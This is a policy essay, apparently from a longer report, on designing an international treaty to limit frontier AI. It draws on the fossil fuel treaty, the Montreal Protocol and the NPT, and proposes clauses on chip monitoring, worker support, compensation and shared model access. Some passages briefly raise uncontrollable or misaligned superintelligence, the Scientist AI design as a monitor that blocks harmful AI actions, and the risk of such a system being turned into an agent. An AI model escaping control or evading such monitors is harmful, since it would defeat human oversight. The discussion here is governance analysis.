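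Violations have also had limited effects. Axios' *Chinese factories are using banned ozone-depleting chemicals* (2019) describes a study that found emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, from eastern China were about 7 million kilograms a year higher in 2014–17 than in 2008–12. The researchers thought new production was the most likely cause. NASA Earth Observatory's *Tracing Changes in Ozone-Depleting Chemicals* reports that later measurements showed the increase was short-lived and should not significantly delay the ozone layer's recovery. Governments had time to notice the extra gas and respond, but they might not have that time if a secret training run produced an uncontrollable system.

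### Fair timing for AI

Later phase-out dates for poor countries add very little warming. In the study by Calverley and Anderson, they add none, because rich countries' allowances shrink by the same amount. The poorest group's extra allowance is about 15 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, which would add less than 0.01°C of warming even if rich countries gave up nothing.

The same concession, later deadlines for some countries, could defeat an AI agreement. A frontier training run ten years after the ban may be at least as dangerous as one today, because the developer would have better algorithms. Companies could also move their work to whichever country had the latest deadline.

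The Montreal Protocol prevented large increases in CFC use by capping use per person, but this would not work for AI chips. A small allowance of CFCs per person has only a small effect, whereas a government could combine its people's chip allowances in one data center. If each developing country could keep one unmonitored H100-equivalent for every 10,000 people, India could keep about 145,000, enough for a training run of 10^26 FLOP in three weeks.

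The ceiling on training therefore has to apply everywhere from the same date. The countries with the most chips and the strongest developers should cut chips first, because they could build a dangerous system soonest. These are mainly the United States and China. Wealth is a poor guide to this order, and Calverley and Anderson's method would probably put the two countries in different groups.

A uniform ceiling is also unfair. Under the MIRI draft, American and Chinese companies could keep running models they had already trained with far more than 10^24 FLOP, while a company in Brazil could never train an equivalent. The NPT's exemption for five nuclear powers is unfair in the same way.

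An agreement could reduce this advantage in three ways. Latecomers could train models up to the present frontier, but then accidents or theft could happen in more places, and it would be hard to stop latecomers from going slightly beyond the frontier. The leaders could withdraw every model above the ceiling, which would treat countries equally but take useful services away from everyone. Or the leaders could keep those models and guarantee other countries access to them.

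Guaranteed access is probably the best of these. It resembles the arrangement that let rich countries make extra CFCs for poor ones, because the dangerous production stays in a few places while others can use the results. After June 2026, though, few governments would rely on a promise that Washington could cancel in an evening, so the guarantee would have to limit the host country's power to cut off foreign users.

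Poorer countries could still have more time to meet duties where delay carries little risk. They might get a year instead of 120 days to register clusters of fewer than 100 chips, for example, as long as they declared larger ones immediately. If the agreement included a schedule for retiring chips, countries with few of them could start later. Separate payments could compensate those that lost income.

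A clause along these lines could read:

1. Each party shall place all clusters above 16 H100-equivalents in declared, monitored sites within 120 days. Developing countries shall have one year for clusters of fewer than 100.
2. Owners may continue to run models that predate this agreement, unless the parties find a model too dangerous to run.
3. A party that withdraws a model shall publish its reasons and give users [number] days' notice. In an emergency it may act at once, but the withdrawal shall lapse after 30 days unless the parties confirm it.
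4. No party shall permit the release of the weights of any model above [level of capability].
5. Parties that host the most capable permitted models shall give users in other parties access on the same terms as their own citizens.

Under this clause, the US government could still have had Fable 5 switched off on the evening of 12 June, but it would have had to publish its reasons and could not have restored access to American organisations first.

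## Supporting those who lose from the limits

An AI agreement needs a counterpart to the fossil fuel treaty's just transition pillar, but its drafters would first have to decide whose losses it should address. In debates about AI, "just transition" usually means help for people who lose their jobs to AI. A limit on AI would protect some of those jobs but destroy other jobs.

### What the fossil pillar offers

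American labour unions and environmental justice groups developed the idea of a just transition in the 1980s, according to Lempriere (2026) in *Q&A*. Unions still put jobs at its centre. The Fossil Fuel Treaty Initiative has widened it to cover whole economies, and proposes retraining, job guarantees and compensation for workers, alongside money and technology for countries that need new sources of income. The University of Amsterdam briefing adds early retirement and public investment in fossil-dependent regions, because clean-energy jobs will not automatically appear in those regions or go to the workers who lose fossil fuel jobs.

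Fossil fuel production pays for more than half the national budget in numerous developing countries, and for over 80% in a few. Newell's *Towards an orderly and just global energy transition* cites an estimate that forty fossil-fuel-dependent states would lose $8 trillion in revenue between 2023 and 2040 if the transition went at a moderate pace. The initiative distinguishes poor producers, which need money, from the Gulf states, which may need only time and technology.

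Debt relief is part of the pillar because debt gives governments a reason to drill. Low- and middle-income countries paid about $415 billion in interest in 2024, and a government that owes dollars can earn them by exporting oil. The Fossil Fuel Treaty Initiative's *Financing a Fair and Fast Energy Transition* (2023) calls for cancelling debts that fund harmful projects or have unfair terms.

To pay for this, Newell and colleagues propose a Global Transition Fund, funded by a tax on fossil fuel profits or by redirected subsidies. The initiative also lists special drawing rights (reserve assets that the International Monetary Fund (IMF) creates for its members) and taxes on financial transactions as sources. IISD's *How Can a Fossil Fuel Levy Cut Emissions and Finance Climate Action?* compares four levies on extraction, including a windfall profits tax and a carbon tax at the wellhead.

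The just transition itself requires fairly modest funding. The Amsterdam briefing cites an expert estimate that developing countries other than China need about $40 billion a year for it by 2030, less than 2% of their total climate investment. Redirected subsidies could cover that many times over, though they would free up less money than campaigners suggest. The initiative writes of redirecting $5.9 trillion a year, but IMF estimates of this size include the unpaid costs of pollution and climate damage, which are not funds governments can spend. Of the $7 trillion the IMF estimated for 2022, about $1.3 trillion was explicit subsidy.

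Very little money is available so far. The Fossil Fuel Treaty Initiative's *Journey Fund Launched to Raise Billions for Just Transition from Fossil Fuels* (2025) announced a private fund with a $10 million pilot and a campaign to raise $200 million. The fund's first projects would bring solar power to 50,000 people in the Colombian Amazon. Private funds are better at financing substitutes than at compensating people, because investors can earn a return on solar panels but not on a miner's early pension.

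Donors may also attach conditions that serve themselves. Newell describes a partnership in which rich countries finance Indonesia's move away from coal, but Indonesia must buy carbon capture technology from Japan, one of the donors. An AI fund that paid out in credits for American cloud services would have the same flaw.

### Spain's coal agreement

In October 2018, Spain's government, unions and mining companies agreed to close most of the country's remaining coal mines by the end of the year. More than 1,000 miners and contractors would lose their jobs. The government promised about €250 million for the mining regions over the following decade. Older miners could retire early, and others could get severance pay, retraining or work restoring the mine sites.

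Bolet, Green and González-Eguino studied the agreement's political effect in *How to Get Coal Country to Vote for Climate Policy*. They compared coal-mining municipalities with similar places elsewhere in Spain, before and after the agreement. In the 2019 election, the governing Socialist party's vote share rose by nearly two percentage points in the coal municipalities relative to the others, even though the government had closed the industry there.

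The result is encouraging for anyone who wants to limit AI, but Spain was an easy case. Its coal industry had been shrinking for decades, and European rules required uncompetitive mines that received closure aid to shut by the end of 2018. Newell cites research finding that countries pledge to give up coal only when they stand to lose few jobs and little else. AI companies are still expanding, so limits would take away growth that their workers and host towns expect. The votes also don't show whether the miners found jobs as good as the ones they lost.

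### Why the UN mechanism stalled

In 2025, governments at COP30 agreed to develop a just transition mechanism. C2ES's *Issues and Options for the Just Transition Mechanism Discussion Paper* (2026) explains that the mechanism was meant to improve international cooperation, technical assistance and knowledge sharing, and that governments had to settle its components by COP31. Its supporters wanted a central hub to help workers and communities around the world. Lempriere reports that governments had disagreed for years about the purpose of just transition work. Developed countries mostly wanted to focus on each country's own workforce, while others wanted support for transitions in developing countries.

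In Antalya, the dispute turned to institutions. The G77 and China, the main negotiating group of developing countries, wanted one tier where governments would set policy and another to give technical help (Kung 2026, *Developing nations back two-tier just transition mechanism structure*). Norway and Japan preferred to use existing bodies. The EU called a new standing body a "red line", and Japan opposed any new financial arrangements, citing its budget (Kung 2026, *Developing countries oppose bid to limit just transition mechanism*).

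Governments agreed to set up the Just Transition Mechanism in phases. Kung (2026), in *Just Transition Mechanism operationalised through phased approach*, reports that negotiators had spent more than 15 hours in closed meetings without agreeing even on its functions. They are due to adopt the functions in November 2027, and until then the mechanism has no governing body or money. An older programme of talks on just transition will continue for three years.

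Kung writes for Third World Network, which campaigns for developing countries, but Carbon Brief, which has no such stake, also describes the outcome as fairly limited or procedural. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, note that governments adopted the just transition decision separately from the summit's cover decision, so the collapse of the cover decision did not cause the limited outcome.

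An AI agreement that set limits immediately and left support for later talks would probably end the same way, because governments that already had the limits they wanted would have little reason to pay. Its drafters should specify the fund's size, board and contributors in the same text as the limits. They should also keep the fund's purpose narrow. The UN mechanism was supposed to serve every kind of transition in every country, which gave governments much to disagree about.

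### People harmed by AI and people harmed by limiting it

A translator who loses work to an existing model gains little from a ban on stronger ones. The ban might protect a lawyer whose job the next model would have taken, but it would harm an electrician who builds data centres. Both the translator and the electrician need help, but only the electrician's loss results from the agreement.

Most support proposals from 2026 are for people like the translator. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* (2026) sorts them by when governments might need them, starting with retraining and wage insurance, which pays part of the difference when a displaced worker takes a lower-paid job. One American wage insurance programme is estimated to have raised the probability of employment by 8–17%, and it largely paid for itself through higher tax revenue and lower benefit payments. Later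 measures include taxes on the output of AI models and public ownership of shares in AI companies.

OpenAI has made similar proposals. According to The Decoder's *Less work, equal pay*, the company wants unemployment benefits, cash payments and training vouchers to expand automatically when warning indicators pass set thresholds, and shrink when the labour market recovers. It also proposes a public wealth fund that would invest in AI companies and the wider economy and pay the returns to citizens.

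National governments can provide nearly all of this support without a treaty, and many displaced workers would need it with or without a limit on AI. Including it in an AI agreement would make the agreement's cost open-ended, because the number of displaced workers depends on how employers use AI. Negotiators would do better to leave it to national law, but they could borrow the automatic trigger, so that payments to a data-centre region would start when construction employment there fell by a set amount.

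The public wealth fund could make a limit harder to agree on. If every citizen received a yearly payment from AI profits, a stricter limit would cut everyone's income. Oil-exporting states already have this problem. A government that expects to negotiate a limit should avoid tying public payments to shares in AI companies beforehand.

### Who would lose from a limit

There are two separate reasons to support someone who loses from the agreement. Support is owed as a matter of justice if the agreement takes away income that people already rely on and they could not reasonably have avoided the loss. It is useful for winning consent if the people concerned could block the agreement or evade it. Some groups meet one test and fail the other:

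| Who loses | Owed as justice? | Useful for consent? | Suitable support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre builders | Yes, for a limited time | Yes, through unions and local politicians | Wage insurance, retraining, moving costs |
| Data-centre regions | Yes, where public services depend on the revenue | Yes | Payments that shrink over several years |
| Chip-making economies | For displaced workers, but hardly for governments or companies | Essential | A guaranteed share of permitted production |
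| Staff of AI companies | No | Yes, for the few with critical skills | Paid work on safety and inspection |
| Lenders and shareholders | Rarely | Sometimes | Payment for property that a government takes |
| Firms that rely on improving models | No | Slightly | Notice, and continued use of existing models |

Goldman Sachs estimates that construction employment tied to US data centres is 319,000 jobs above trend, according to *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Fortune, December 2026). Some of this work would continue, because the clause proposed earlier would cap chip production rather than ban data centres. But construction jobs end when a building is finished. In *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), the state's Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission found that a typical centre needs about 1,500 workers at the peak of construction and about 50 once it is running. Many electricians and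 pipefitters could move to work on power grids, factories or housing, so time-limited help suits them better than a permanent payment.

Towns can't move elsewhere if the limits reduce the tax revenue they get from data centres. The commission found that in five Virginia localities with established data centres, the industry provided up to 31% of local revenue. Much of that comes from taxes on computer equipment, whose taxable value falls as it ages. If owners replaced fewer chips, a county could lose school funding even if all its data centres stayed open. Its residents have a better claim to support than the companies do, since few residents chose to depend on AI.

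The chip-making economies have more to lose in total. Semiconductors made up about a quarter of South Korea's exports in 2025. Taiwan's TSMC had revenue of more than $120 billion that year, and the Dutch company ASML had sales of about €33 billion. AI accounts for only part of these figures. All three economies are rich, so they have a weaker claim to compensation than an indebted oil exporter. But a limit on chip production would have to apply in their factories, so an agreement could hardly work without them.

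Chip makers may also lose less than they fear. If a cap reduced the number of AI chips sold by 30% and the scarcity raised prices by 50%, revenue would rise by 5% (0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05). Oil exporters have long restricted production for this reason. Revenue could still fall if demand dropped too, which could happen once nobody is allowed to use the chips for frontier training. Higher chip prices would also do little for ASML, the Dutch company that makes chip-making machines, because chip makers with a production cap would order fewer new machines. The Dutch government might therefore need more persuading than Taiwan's.

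Some software companies rely on models continuing to improve, because their products barely work today and they expect the next model to fix them. A limit might ruin some of these companies, but they would keep every model they now use and lose only an improvement that nobody had promised them.

### Investors who knew the risk

The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026, according to *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (Reuters, November 2026). A limit could turn some of what these bonds paid for into stranded assets, which lose their value early because of a change in policy, technology or demand.

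The case for compensation is that these investments were legal and that governments encouraged many of them with subsidies and fast permits. There is a precedent in the energy industry, where Germany agreed to pay the power companies RWE and LEAG up to €4.35 billion for closing plants that burn lignite, a soft brown coal. Critics objected that rising carbon prices would have closed many of the plants anyway.

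However, AI investors had plenty of warning. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement calling reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. The superintelligence statement followed in October 2025 and the American moratorium bill in March 2026. Anyone who lent money for a frontier data centre after that could have known that governments might restrict it.

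A risk that investors know about also lowers the price they pay. Let V be the value of an asset without a limit, W its value with one, and π the probability that investors give to a limit. If they expect no compensation and are neutral about risk, they will pay

(1 − π) × V + π × W

An asset worth 100 without a limit and 40 with one would sell for 88 if the chance of a limit were 20%. If a limit is then imposed and the government compensates the investor for the full loss of 60, the investor ends up with 100 after paying 88, and taxpayers have covered a risk for which the investor had already received a discount. Investors who expected this compensation would pay the full 100, and companies would build more of what the treaty was meant to restrict.

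Some investors may have assumed there was no chance of a limit and paid 100. They would lose 60, but their failure to consider a public warning is a weak reason for taxpayers to compensate them. Pension savers deserve more sympathy, since most of them never chose to own AI shares. If a fall in share prices left some of them poor, governments could help them directly, which would cost far less than compensating every shareholder. A central bank might also have to lend to solvent banks during a panic, which would protect the financial system without covering investors' losses.

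Stranded losses in AI may also be smaller than the total invested. At the 2025 price used earlier, an H100 with its share of a server cost about $31,000. If its owner writes off the cost evenly over five years, $18,600 remains after two. Suppose a ban on frontier training reduces what the chip can earn by only 20%, because the owner can still use it to run existing models. The stranded loss is then about $3,700. Closing a coal plant early can eliminate decades of expected income, but most AI chips will be obsolete within a few years whatever governments do.

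Compensation is justified in some narrower cases. A government that takes or destroys chips should pay the owner their remaining value, and one that orders a university to move a small cluster into a monitored site should pay for the move. Governments should also honour specific written promises, such as a contract guaranteeing a company the use of a site for twenty years. Any other payment to investors buys their consent, and negotiators should judge it by whether it makes an agreement more likely.

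### Could AI companies sue?

Many investment treaties let a foreign investor take a government to an international tribunal instead of a national court. Investors typically argue that a new measure amounts to expropriation or defeats expectations they could fairly rely on. After Italy banned oil drilling near its coast, the British company Rockhopper brought a claim under the Energy Charter Treaty and in 2022 won an award of about €190 million plus interest. Italy had left the treaty in 2016, but a sunset clause protected existing investments for another twenty years. A review committee annulled the award in 2025.

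The Amsterdam researchers want governments to exclude fossil fuel investments from future treaties, declare that existing ones do not prevent climate action, and act together to neutralise sunset clauses. The initiative calls for overhauling the whole system.

AI companies could bring claims too, though only some could take them to a tribunal. A company generally can't use an investment treaty against its own government, so OpenAI or Anthropic would have to challenge American limits in American courts. The United States has no investment treaty in force with China or Taiwan, so TSMC has no direct route to a tribunal over its factories in Arizona. Samsung, which is building a chip factory in Texas, could use the trade agreement between the United States and South Korea. American companies with data centres abroad could sue some of their host governments.

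National security would often be a strong defence. Under the US–Korea agreement, a tribunal must accept the security exception once a government invokes it. Other treaties protect governments less. When India cancelled a satellite company's contract and cited military needs, a tribunal ruled in 2016 that those needs justified taking only 60% of the radio spectrum at issue, and held India liable for the rest.

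The tobacco company Philip Morris lost two cases that would help a government defending limits on AI. In 2016 a tribunal upheld Uruguay's rules on cigarette packaging as a legitimate use of the state's power to protect public health. A different tribunal had already refused to hear the company's claim against Australia, because Philip Morris had moved its Australian business under a Hong Kong subsidiary when the dispute was already foreseeable. An AI company that reorganised after treaty talks began could face the same objection.

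A general cap on training would therefore be fairly easy to defend, while an order to destroy chips, or one that hit foreign companies harder than domestic ones, would be riskier. Members of an AI agreement could remove most of the risk by agreeing that investors may not use treaties between member countries to challenge measures the agreement requires. Investors from countries outside the agreement could still bring challenges, so members would also have to renegotiate some treaties with those countries.

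### Weapons scientists and AI researchers

When the Soviet Union collapsed, thousands of its weapons scientists lost most of their income. Western governments feared that some would sell their skills to states that wanted nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. In 1992 the United States, the European Community, Japan and Russia agreed to create the International Science and Technology Center, which opened in Moscow in 1994. It paid former weapons scientists to do civilian research, often with Western partners. Over two decades it supported more than 70,000 scientists and technicians with more than $800 million, or a little over $10,000 each.

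There is some evidence that such grants worked. For *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (2005), Ball and Gerber surveyed 602 Russian physicists, chemists and biologists. About 20% said they would consider working in North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq. Scientists with Western grants were significantly less likely to say so, but those with Russian grants were not. However, the survey measured intentions, and scientists who won Western grants may have differed from the others in ways the researchers could not observe.

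Money also reached people who posed little risk. In 2007, US government auditors examined a related Department of Energy programme and found that more than half of the scientists in the projects they checked had never claimed any weapons experience. Russia later withdrew from the Moscow centre, which moved to Kazakhstan.

The same danger would exist under an AI agreement, since a researcher who knows how to train frontier models could help a secret project or a country outside the treaty. But the programme would have to be designed differently. Soviet scientists were poor enough for a small grant to matter, whereas leading AI researchers are among the best-paid employees in the world, and many could live on their savings. Money alone would not keep them in the programme, so the work would also have to be interesting and respected.

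The agreement itself would create work for AI companies' technical staff. Inspections would need people who can recognise a disguised training run, and the exit condition might depend on progress in safety research. If 300 of the top AI companies' 5,000 or so technical staff are critical, paying them $1 million a year each would cost $300 million. Paying all 5,000 an average of $300,000 would cost $1.5 billion, and both sums are small compared with the investment at stake.

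Many people would find it offensive that a builder would get help for two years while someone who had grown rich from the dangerous work would get a well-paid new job. However, the salary would pay researchers for work that the agreement needs, and nobody would owe them compensation for the jobs they lost. The programme should therefore hire by skill and stop paying people who do no useful work. The programme would also keep a trained workforce together, so a country that left the agreement could restart frontier development sooner. Mixing nationalities in each team would reduce that risk, because no single government could then take over a whole team.

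### Treaty text and funding

An article on support could contain these provisions:

1. The parties shall create a fund for workers, localities and developing countries that lose existing income because of this agreement. It shall not compensate anyone for profits they only expected.
2. The fund shall pay displaced workers [number]% of the difference between their old and new wages, up to a maximum, for two years.
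3. A party that takes or destroys chips shall pay their remaining value. A party that orders an owner to move chips shall pay for the move.
4. No investor may use an investment treaty between the parties to challenge a measure that this agreement requires.
5. The fund shall employ researchers from all parties on safety and inspection.
6. Chip makers shall pay the fund [amount] for each H100-equivalent they sell.

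If all 319,000 extra American construction jobs disappeared and each worker received $20,000 a year for two years, the support would cost roughly $6.4 billion a year. The real figure would probably be lower, because many workers would soon find similar work. Payments to regions and developing countries would be additional and would last longer.

A charge of $2,000 per H100-equivalent would raise $10 billion a year if factories sold five million H100-equivalents annually. The charge is about 6% of the 2025 price of an H100 with its server. Like a carbon tax at the wellhead, it would apply at a few sites where officials can count the product. If a production cap raised chip prices, the charge would also capture part of the chip makers' windfall.

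A yearly fee on every chip in the international register would cover more chips, including those already installed. But it would give owners a reason to hide chips from inspectors, and an accurate register matters more to the agreement than the extra revenue.

Income from either charge would fall if the parties lowered production or retired chips, just as a tax on oil raises less when people pump less. The parties should therefore promise fixed contributions for the first few years, when most of the layoffs would happen. They should also bar the fund from investing in AI companies or chip makers, whose shares would probably fall at the same time as claims on the fund rose.

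## What takes the place of renewable energy

The fossil fuel treaty would restrict fuels that have a working substitute. Wind and solar power can run the same lights and factories as coal or gas. An AI agreement would restrict capability itself, so a substitute is harder to find.

### How much the fossil fuel treaty depends on its substitute

The Fossil Fuel Non-Proliferation Treaty Initiative calls the transition pillar a "pre-requisite" for the other two, because governments will give up fossil fuels only if they are confident they will have other energy. Its *Fossil Fuel Exit Strategy* (2021) presents modelling by researchers in Sydney, who found that every region could replace fossil fuels with renewables and still supply everyone with reliable energy.

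*Renewable power generation costs in 2025* (Dardour, Ayres and Zamora, 2026), a report for the International Renewable Energy Agency, found that more than 90% of new large renewable projects produced cheaper electricity than the cheapest new fossil fuel plant. The table combines the report's figures with figures for coal and round-the-clock solar from pv magazine's *Firm solar and storage costs fall to $54/MWh, says IRENA* (2026). Each figure is a plant's lifetime cost divided by the electricity it produces.

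| New power source | Cost per megawatt-hour |
|---|---|
| Onshore wind | $33 |
| Solar | $44 |
| Offshore wind | $78 |
| Solar with batteries, round the clock at sunny sites | $54–82 |
| Coal in China | $70–85 |
| Gas | $50–60 where gas is cheap, about $100 where it is expensive |

Since 2010 the cost of solar power has fallen by 89%, onshore wind by 71% and large batteries by about 95%. A government that did not build coal plants in 2010 can therefore meet its needs far more cheaply today. But solar costs did not fall in 2025, and Dardour and colleagues expect slower declines over the next decade. Solar with batteries still costs more than gas in some countries with cheap gas. Poor countries also pay more to borrow, which matters because most of the cost of a solar farm comes before it produces any power.

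### Existing models at falling prices

The obvious substitute for stronger AI is the AI that people already have, which the MIRI draft would let them keep using. The cost of a given level of AI ability is also falling much faster than the cost of solar power. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate for Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question.

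Most of that fall would stop under a ban on new models, because customers save money by switching to newer ones. *The Price of Progress* found only one case in its data of a company changing the price of a closed model already on sale. It also separated the causes of falling prices on two benchmarks between April 2024 and November 2025:

| Cause | Yearly fall in cost | Would it survive a ban on new models? |
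|---|---|---|
| Better algorithms, training data and model designs | About 3-fold | Mostly not |
| Cheaper hardware | About 1.4-fold | Yes, while chips keep improving |
| Competition between sellers | About 1.2- to 2.5-fold | Until profit margins run out |

The range for competition comes from comparing the study's results for all models with those for open-weight models. The total falls in the study were about 5-fold and 12-fold, so the breakdown fits the 13-fold estimate only roughly.

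Cheaper hardware alone would cut the cost of AI work from $100 today to about $70 next year. Competition could reduce that to between $28 and $61. At the full 13-fold rate, the same work would cost less than $8. Engineers could save more by running unchanged models more efficiently, but *The Price of Progress* does not separate those savings from the ones that need new models. The MIRI draft would also restrict research on more efficient chips, so hardware costs would fall more slowly.

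A freeze would also slow the fall in costs in another way. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of achieving a given score falls 75-fold a year when the score is first reached, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. If nobody could reach new levels of capability, the existing ones would all pass this early period of fast cost reductions, and even continued work on cheaper models would bring smaller savings.

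Developers could keep prices falling by training small models that match today's best. However, the same methods would let them train more capable models within a fixed limit on training, making the limit less effective. Energy has no such conflict, since a cheaper solar panel does not help anyone burn coal. An AI agreement that slowed algorithmic progress would also slow improvements in its own substitute for renewable energy.

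Existing models would also leave some demand unmet. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that none of six models tested in November 2026 did the group's own work tasks to the standard it sets for an employee. *The Price of Progress* found that running the best available model on a benchmark became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year, even as older levels of performance got cheaper. This suggests that some customers will pay much more for higher capability.

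Users could get somewhat better answers from a frozen model by letting it work for longer. On the science test, about half the measured progress coincided with higher spending per question. But using more computing power to answer questions is also one way to get around a training limit, so negotiators could not promise unlimited use of the strongest existing models.

### Narrow systems for medicine, science and driving

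An agreement could also permit stronger AI in particular fields. Regulators could approve larger training runs for medicine and self-driving cars, and MIRI's draft explicitly allows narrow uses such as scientific discovery and industrial automation.

The best precedent is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. AlphaFold 2 solved a problem that had occupied biologists for decades, even though it took far less than 10^24 FLOP to train. It cannot write software or plan a cyberattack. For tasks like this, a narrow system may be both better and safer than a general one.

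Some newer scientific models would need an exemption. ESM3, a protein model from 2024, used slightly more than 10^24 FLOP, and Evo 2, a DNA model from 2025, used about twice that. Narrow models can still be harmful, since a system that designs useful proteins might also help someone design a toxin. For this reason, Evo 2's developers trained it without data on viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms.

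The line between narrow and general AI is also becoming less clear. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, built an experimental driving model on Google's general-purpose Gemini because knowledge of the wider world helps a car interpret unusual scenes. "Scientific discovery" is even harder to classify, because a system that could form hypotheses and run experiments in any science could also do AI research, which the agreement is meant to restrict.

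An exemption should therefore depend on what a system can do outside its field. A regulator could require developers to train it only on data from that field, limit its outputs to a fixed form such as a diagnosis or a protein structure, and test it for general abilities such as programming. A medical model that broke these limits or showed general abilities would count as a general model, whatever its developer called it. The exemption would protect many of the medical benefits that critics of a limit fear losing, but it would not give lawyers or programmers a better assistant.

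### Scientist AI

A third possible substitute is a general system with a safer design. In a 2025 paper, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI", which would explain and predict events without pursuing goals of its own. Bengio launched a nonprofit, LawZero, that year to develop it.

The design has two parts. A world model proposes theories that could explain the available data, and an inference machine answers questions by weighing those theories. If D is the data and T is a possible theory, the probability of answer y to question x is

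P(y | x, D) = Σ P(y | x, T) × P(T | D)

where the sum runs over all the theories. If two theories fit the data equally well and disagree about whether a drug is safe, the system should report that it is unsure. Present chatbots learn partly by producing answers that people rate highly, which can reward them for sounding confident or agreeable.

Bengio and colleagues want scientists to use the system for research. They also want it to check other AI systems by estimating the probability that a proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if that probability is too high. In a 2024 paper, Bengio and others proved that such a check can set an upper bound on the probability of harm, even when the correct theory is unknown, by searching for theories that are both plausible and pessimistic.

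These results are mathematical and assume that the system can estimate the probabilities well. Nobody can calculate those probabilities exactly for a problem as complicated as the real world, so a practical system would have to approximate them with a neural network. The 2025 paper set out a research plan and did not demonstrate a working Scientist AI, whereas solar panels were already on sale when campaigners proposed the fossil fuel treaty.

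A Scientist AI might also conflict with the agreement's limits. Its estimates should improve with more computing power, so its developers would probably want training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Someone could also turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking which action would best achieve a goal and carrying out the answer. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this danger. It would be safer to treat the design as a possible way to meet the exit condition than to exempt it from the start. Developers could test small versions under the ordinary limit, and the parties could approve larger ones if the tests went well.

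### The advantage of having the best system

A country that replaces a coal plant with a wind farm gets electricity whatever its neighbours do. A frontier AI system, however, is valuable partly because rivals do not have one as good, and none of the three substitutes provides an advantage over rivals. A country could use existing models, AlphaFold and a Scientist AI and still fear that another country was secretly building something stronger.

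In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on the MIRI proposal, Scher (2025) argues that a misaligned superintelligence would give no strategic advantage because it would kill its owner too. This argument could persuade a government that already believes alignment is unsolved, but it does not apply to systems a little stronger than today's, which might give an army better cyberweapons without threatening everyone's survival.

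An agreement can replace some of the military advantage with an assurance that rivals have stopped too. This assurance appeals more to a country that is behind than to the leader, which is why Scher and colleagues count the loss of the American lead as a drawback of their plan.

The commercial advantage is harder to replace. If no company could release a stronger model, rivals would catch up and compete mainly on price. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that can run on a consumer graphics chip trail the frontier by a year or less. A company with a fixed level of capability would therefore struggle to keep its market position. Competition would make frozen AI cheaper for users but reduce its developers' profits.

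Scher puts the market for CFCs at about $10 billion around the time of the Montreal Protocol, whereas Nvidia alone was worth $4 trillion in 2025. A market's size and a company's share value aren't directly comparable, but Scher still estimates that the AI industry is roughly 30 times larger than the CFC market was. CFC makers could also sell the replacement chemicals. AI companies could sell access to existing models, but probably for less profit than investors expect from stronger ones.

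### The bargain in the nuclear treaty

The NPT offered civilian technology, but it did not offer a substitute for the military advantage of a bomb either. Article IV makes peaceful nuclear energy an "inalienable right" for parties that keep their promises on weapons, and requires parties to help others develop it if they can, with particular regard for developing countries. Newell and Simms call this exchange part of the treaty's "basic bargain".

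The weakness of Article IV is that civilian programmes can reduce the work needed to build a bomb. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need 3–5%, and weapons typically use about 90%. The early stages of enrichment take most of the effort because they remove most of the unwanted material. A plant that has enriched uranium to 4.5% has done about three-quarters of the work needed to reach 90%.

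Reactors also produce plutonium, which a government can extract from used fuel. In 1974 India, which had not joined the NPT, exploded a nuclear device using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. North Korea joined the treaty but announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

Political scientists disagree about how often this happens. Matthew Fuhrmann (2009) studied more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements and found that countries receiving such help were more likely to start weapons programmes. Nicholas Miller (2017) found that countries with nuclear power programmes were not significantly more likely to acquire weapons. Miller argues this is because foreign governments watch these countries more closely and the countries have more to lose from sanctions.

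After India's test, supplier countries tightened their controls on the equipment for enriching uranium and extracting plutonium. Since 2019 the International Atomic Energy Agency has also kept a reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan. Eligible countries can buy from it if their usual supplier cuts them off, so they can get fuel without their own enrichment plants. An AI agreement could likewise distinguish between using a model and having the means to build one.

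### Access for states that forgo frontier AI

Scher and colleagues suggest offering countries access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses as a reason to join their agreement. "Access" could mean several things, with different risks:

| What a country receives | What it could do towards a banned system | Could the supplier withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a model over the internet | Train a smaller model on the outputs, or get help with AI research | Yes, within hours |
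| Use of a model in a jointly run regional site | The same, or steal the weights | Only with its partners' agreement |
| The model's weights | Retrain the model, or copy it for others | No |
| AI chips | Train new models | Only by removing or disabling them |

Ordinary internet access is the safest option, but it would leave users dependent on one government, as the withdrawal of Fable 5 showed. Jointly run regional sites are a better basis for a treaty. India, Brazil and Kenya might each host one, with guards and technical staff from several countries. The weights would stay on site, and users would send requests remotely.

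The chips at these sites would be useful and dangerous in the same way as chips elsewhere. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped AI chips worth 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026. One per cent of that, or 20,000 H100-equivalents, could produce roughly 170 million 1,000-token replies a day from a model with a trillion weights, if the chips ran at 20% of their top speed. At 40% of top speed, which is typical of training, the same chips could complete a 10^24 FLOP training run in about a day and a half.

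Scher describes one way to separate the two uses. Large training runs need groups of chips to exchange a lot of data, while groups that only run models need to exchange very little. A site could therefore use deliberately slow connections between small groups of chips. This would work less well if researchers found better ways to train models across slow connections.

An AI version of Article IV could read:

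1. All parties may develop and use AI for purposes that this agreement permits.
2. Parties that host the most capable permitted models shall place working copies in regional sites under joint control.
3. Users in every party that keeps to the limits shall have access to these models. Developing countries shall pay no more than the cost of running them.
4. Each region shall receive computing capacity in proportion to its population, up to [number] H100-equivalents. Hospitals, schools and public research shall have priority.
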